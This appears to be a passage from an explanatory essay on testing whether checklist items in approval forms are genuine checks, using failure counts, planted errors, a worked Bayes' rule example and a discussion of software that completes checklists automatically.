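A procedure that begins as a formality can also become a real check, as the surgical checklist did in Alberta once hospitals received regular audits with feedback. HSSIB's *Culture follows structure* argues that aviation, nuclear power and rail greatly reduced harm by making safety management a formal, regulated part of running an organisation. Those industries also gained better equipment during that time, so safety management can't explain all of the reduction. A department that only collects forms,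 without audits and feedback, can't count on the change seen in Alberta.

Audits can uncover more than their reports contain. The hospital boards that Gelderen (2017) studied thought internal audits were effective, partly because auditors interviewed staff and visited sites, where they could pick up signs of poor communication or an unsafe culture. But the boards complained that the written reports left these signs out. This is the boards' own opinion of their audits, but it suggests asking the auditor what worried them as well as reading the report.

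### Four tests for an empty item

An office can begin with its old forms and count how often each item has failed. Suppose 400 documents passed "sources verified" without a single failure. If 1% of documents contained a false source and reviewers caught every one, the chance of 400 passes in a row would be:

0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

If reviewers caught only 60% of false sources, the chance of an unbroken run of passes would be about 9%. Such a run is therefore suspicious unless the office has good reason to think false sources are very rare. The count of failures should include boxes that an approver first left blank and ticked only after the analyst had fixed the problem.

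The answers should also vary with the document. A colleague can remove the title from the completed form for the hospital paper and check whether the form could equally describe the water-prices paper. If it could, it contains nothing specific to either document. Copied sentences can hide this problem, because "Alternatives considered in depth and found less suitable" looks more thoughtful than a tick but fits any paper.

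A failed item must change what happens to the document. The office can check whether the last ten failures led anyone to delay, correct or withdraw the document. If the usual response was an email asking the deputy director to complete the form, the item tests only whether she completed it. Some failures should allow approval with a written reason, since a late annex may not justify delaying an urgent paper. But if every failure ends in approval without a change, the reviewer soon learns that finding a problem only makes more work.

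To test whether someone could complete the form without reading the document, the organiser gives a colleague the blank form and the document's cover page. If the colleague gives the same answers as the deputy director, the deputy director's form is no evidence that she read the document. It is fine for a few items, such as the version number, to be answerable from the cover page alone, but the important ones should require reading the document.

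These tests show that an item is suspect, and planting errors then shows whether reviewers' answers to it differ between faulty and sound documents. Suppose 20 of the 400 documents are test copies with planted false sources, and the other 380 have sound sources. The table compares three ways reviewers might use the box.

| Invented results for "sources verified" | Ticks everything | Ticks nine in ten at random | Ticks after a real check |
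|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked, with a false source | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Ticked, with sound sources | 380 of 380 | 342 of 380 | 361 of 380 |
| Chance that a ticked document has a false source | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that an unticked document has one | No unticked documents | 5% | 39% |

Before looking at the form, the minister's office knows that 20 of the 400 documents, or 5%, have a false source. The odds are 20 to 380. Bayes' rule updates them as follows:

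odds after a tick = odds before × (chance of a tick if a source is false ÷ chance of a tick if the sources are sound)

If reviewers tick everything, both chances are 100%. Their ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 20 to 380 and the tick carries no information. Random ticking also gives a ratio of 1, but it produces some failures, so someone who only counted failures could mistake it for a real check. With the real check, the ratio is 40% divided by 95%, or about 0.42, so a tick more than halves the risk. A missing tick changes the risk more, raising it from 5% to 39%.

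An office whose checkbox misses 20 errors out of 20 should stop telling anyone that its sources are verified, even though the result doesn't prove that the box never catches anything.

### Forms that fill themselves in

Software can now complete a checklist without anyone reading the checklist or the document. *CheckSupport* (Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that does this for scientific papers. The tool uses the opening of a paper to choose a reporting checklist, extracts the relevant passages for each section, and answers each item or records that the information is missing. This takes an average of 12.5 seconds on an ordinary computer.

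Tripathi and colleagues tested it on recent papers about AI in radiology. They saw no invented content, and its answers matched those of experts on 88% of items. If errors were independent, a twelve-item form completed with that accuracy would have about a one-in-five chance of having every answer right. The test used Llama 3.1, an older model, so a current one would probably do better.

Such a tool could be a better way to find missing content than asking authors. In the *PLOS ONE* trial, most authors returned the form, but the typical paper still failed most of the requirements. A tool that marks an item as missing at least gives the editor something to act on. But Tripathi and colleagues tested whether the tool found what a paper reports, not whether what it reports is true.

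Automatic completion also makes a finished form much weaker evidence that a person paid attention. A page number beside every item used to mean that somebody had probably spent time looking for the pages. When Huang and colleagues used a standard keyword search to look for 18 figures in 1,406 pages of banks' annual reports, it ranked the right page first for 13 of them and in the top three for all 18. They distinguish finding a page from verifying the number in its table, but a form that requires only page numbers doesn't show whether anyone verified the figures.

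The order of a reviewer's steps is harder to fake than a page number. Huang and colleagues propose that an accountant record an independent estimate before seeing the AI system's answer, then compare the answer with its sources and write a conclusion. The log shows whether the estimate came first, although the accountant could still have got it from another chatbot.

Nobody has yet shown that the procedure improves judgement. The paper describing it tests how consistently two people classified 20 invented cases and whether the software kept its records properly. It warns that compulsory verification can "become ceremonial", and that an accountant may stick to a mistaken first estimate.

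The deputy director's office should label the answers supplied by software and keep them separate from hers. The office can also plant errors in a test copy of the completed form. For example, the form might cite page 31 for the savings estimate when page 31 is a map of bus routes. If she signs it, she has approved the form without comparing it with the document.
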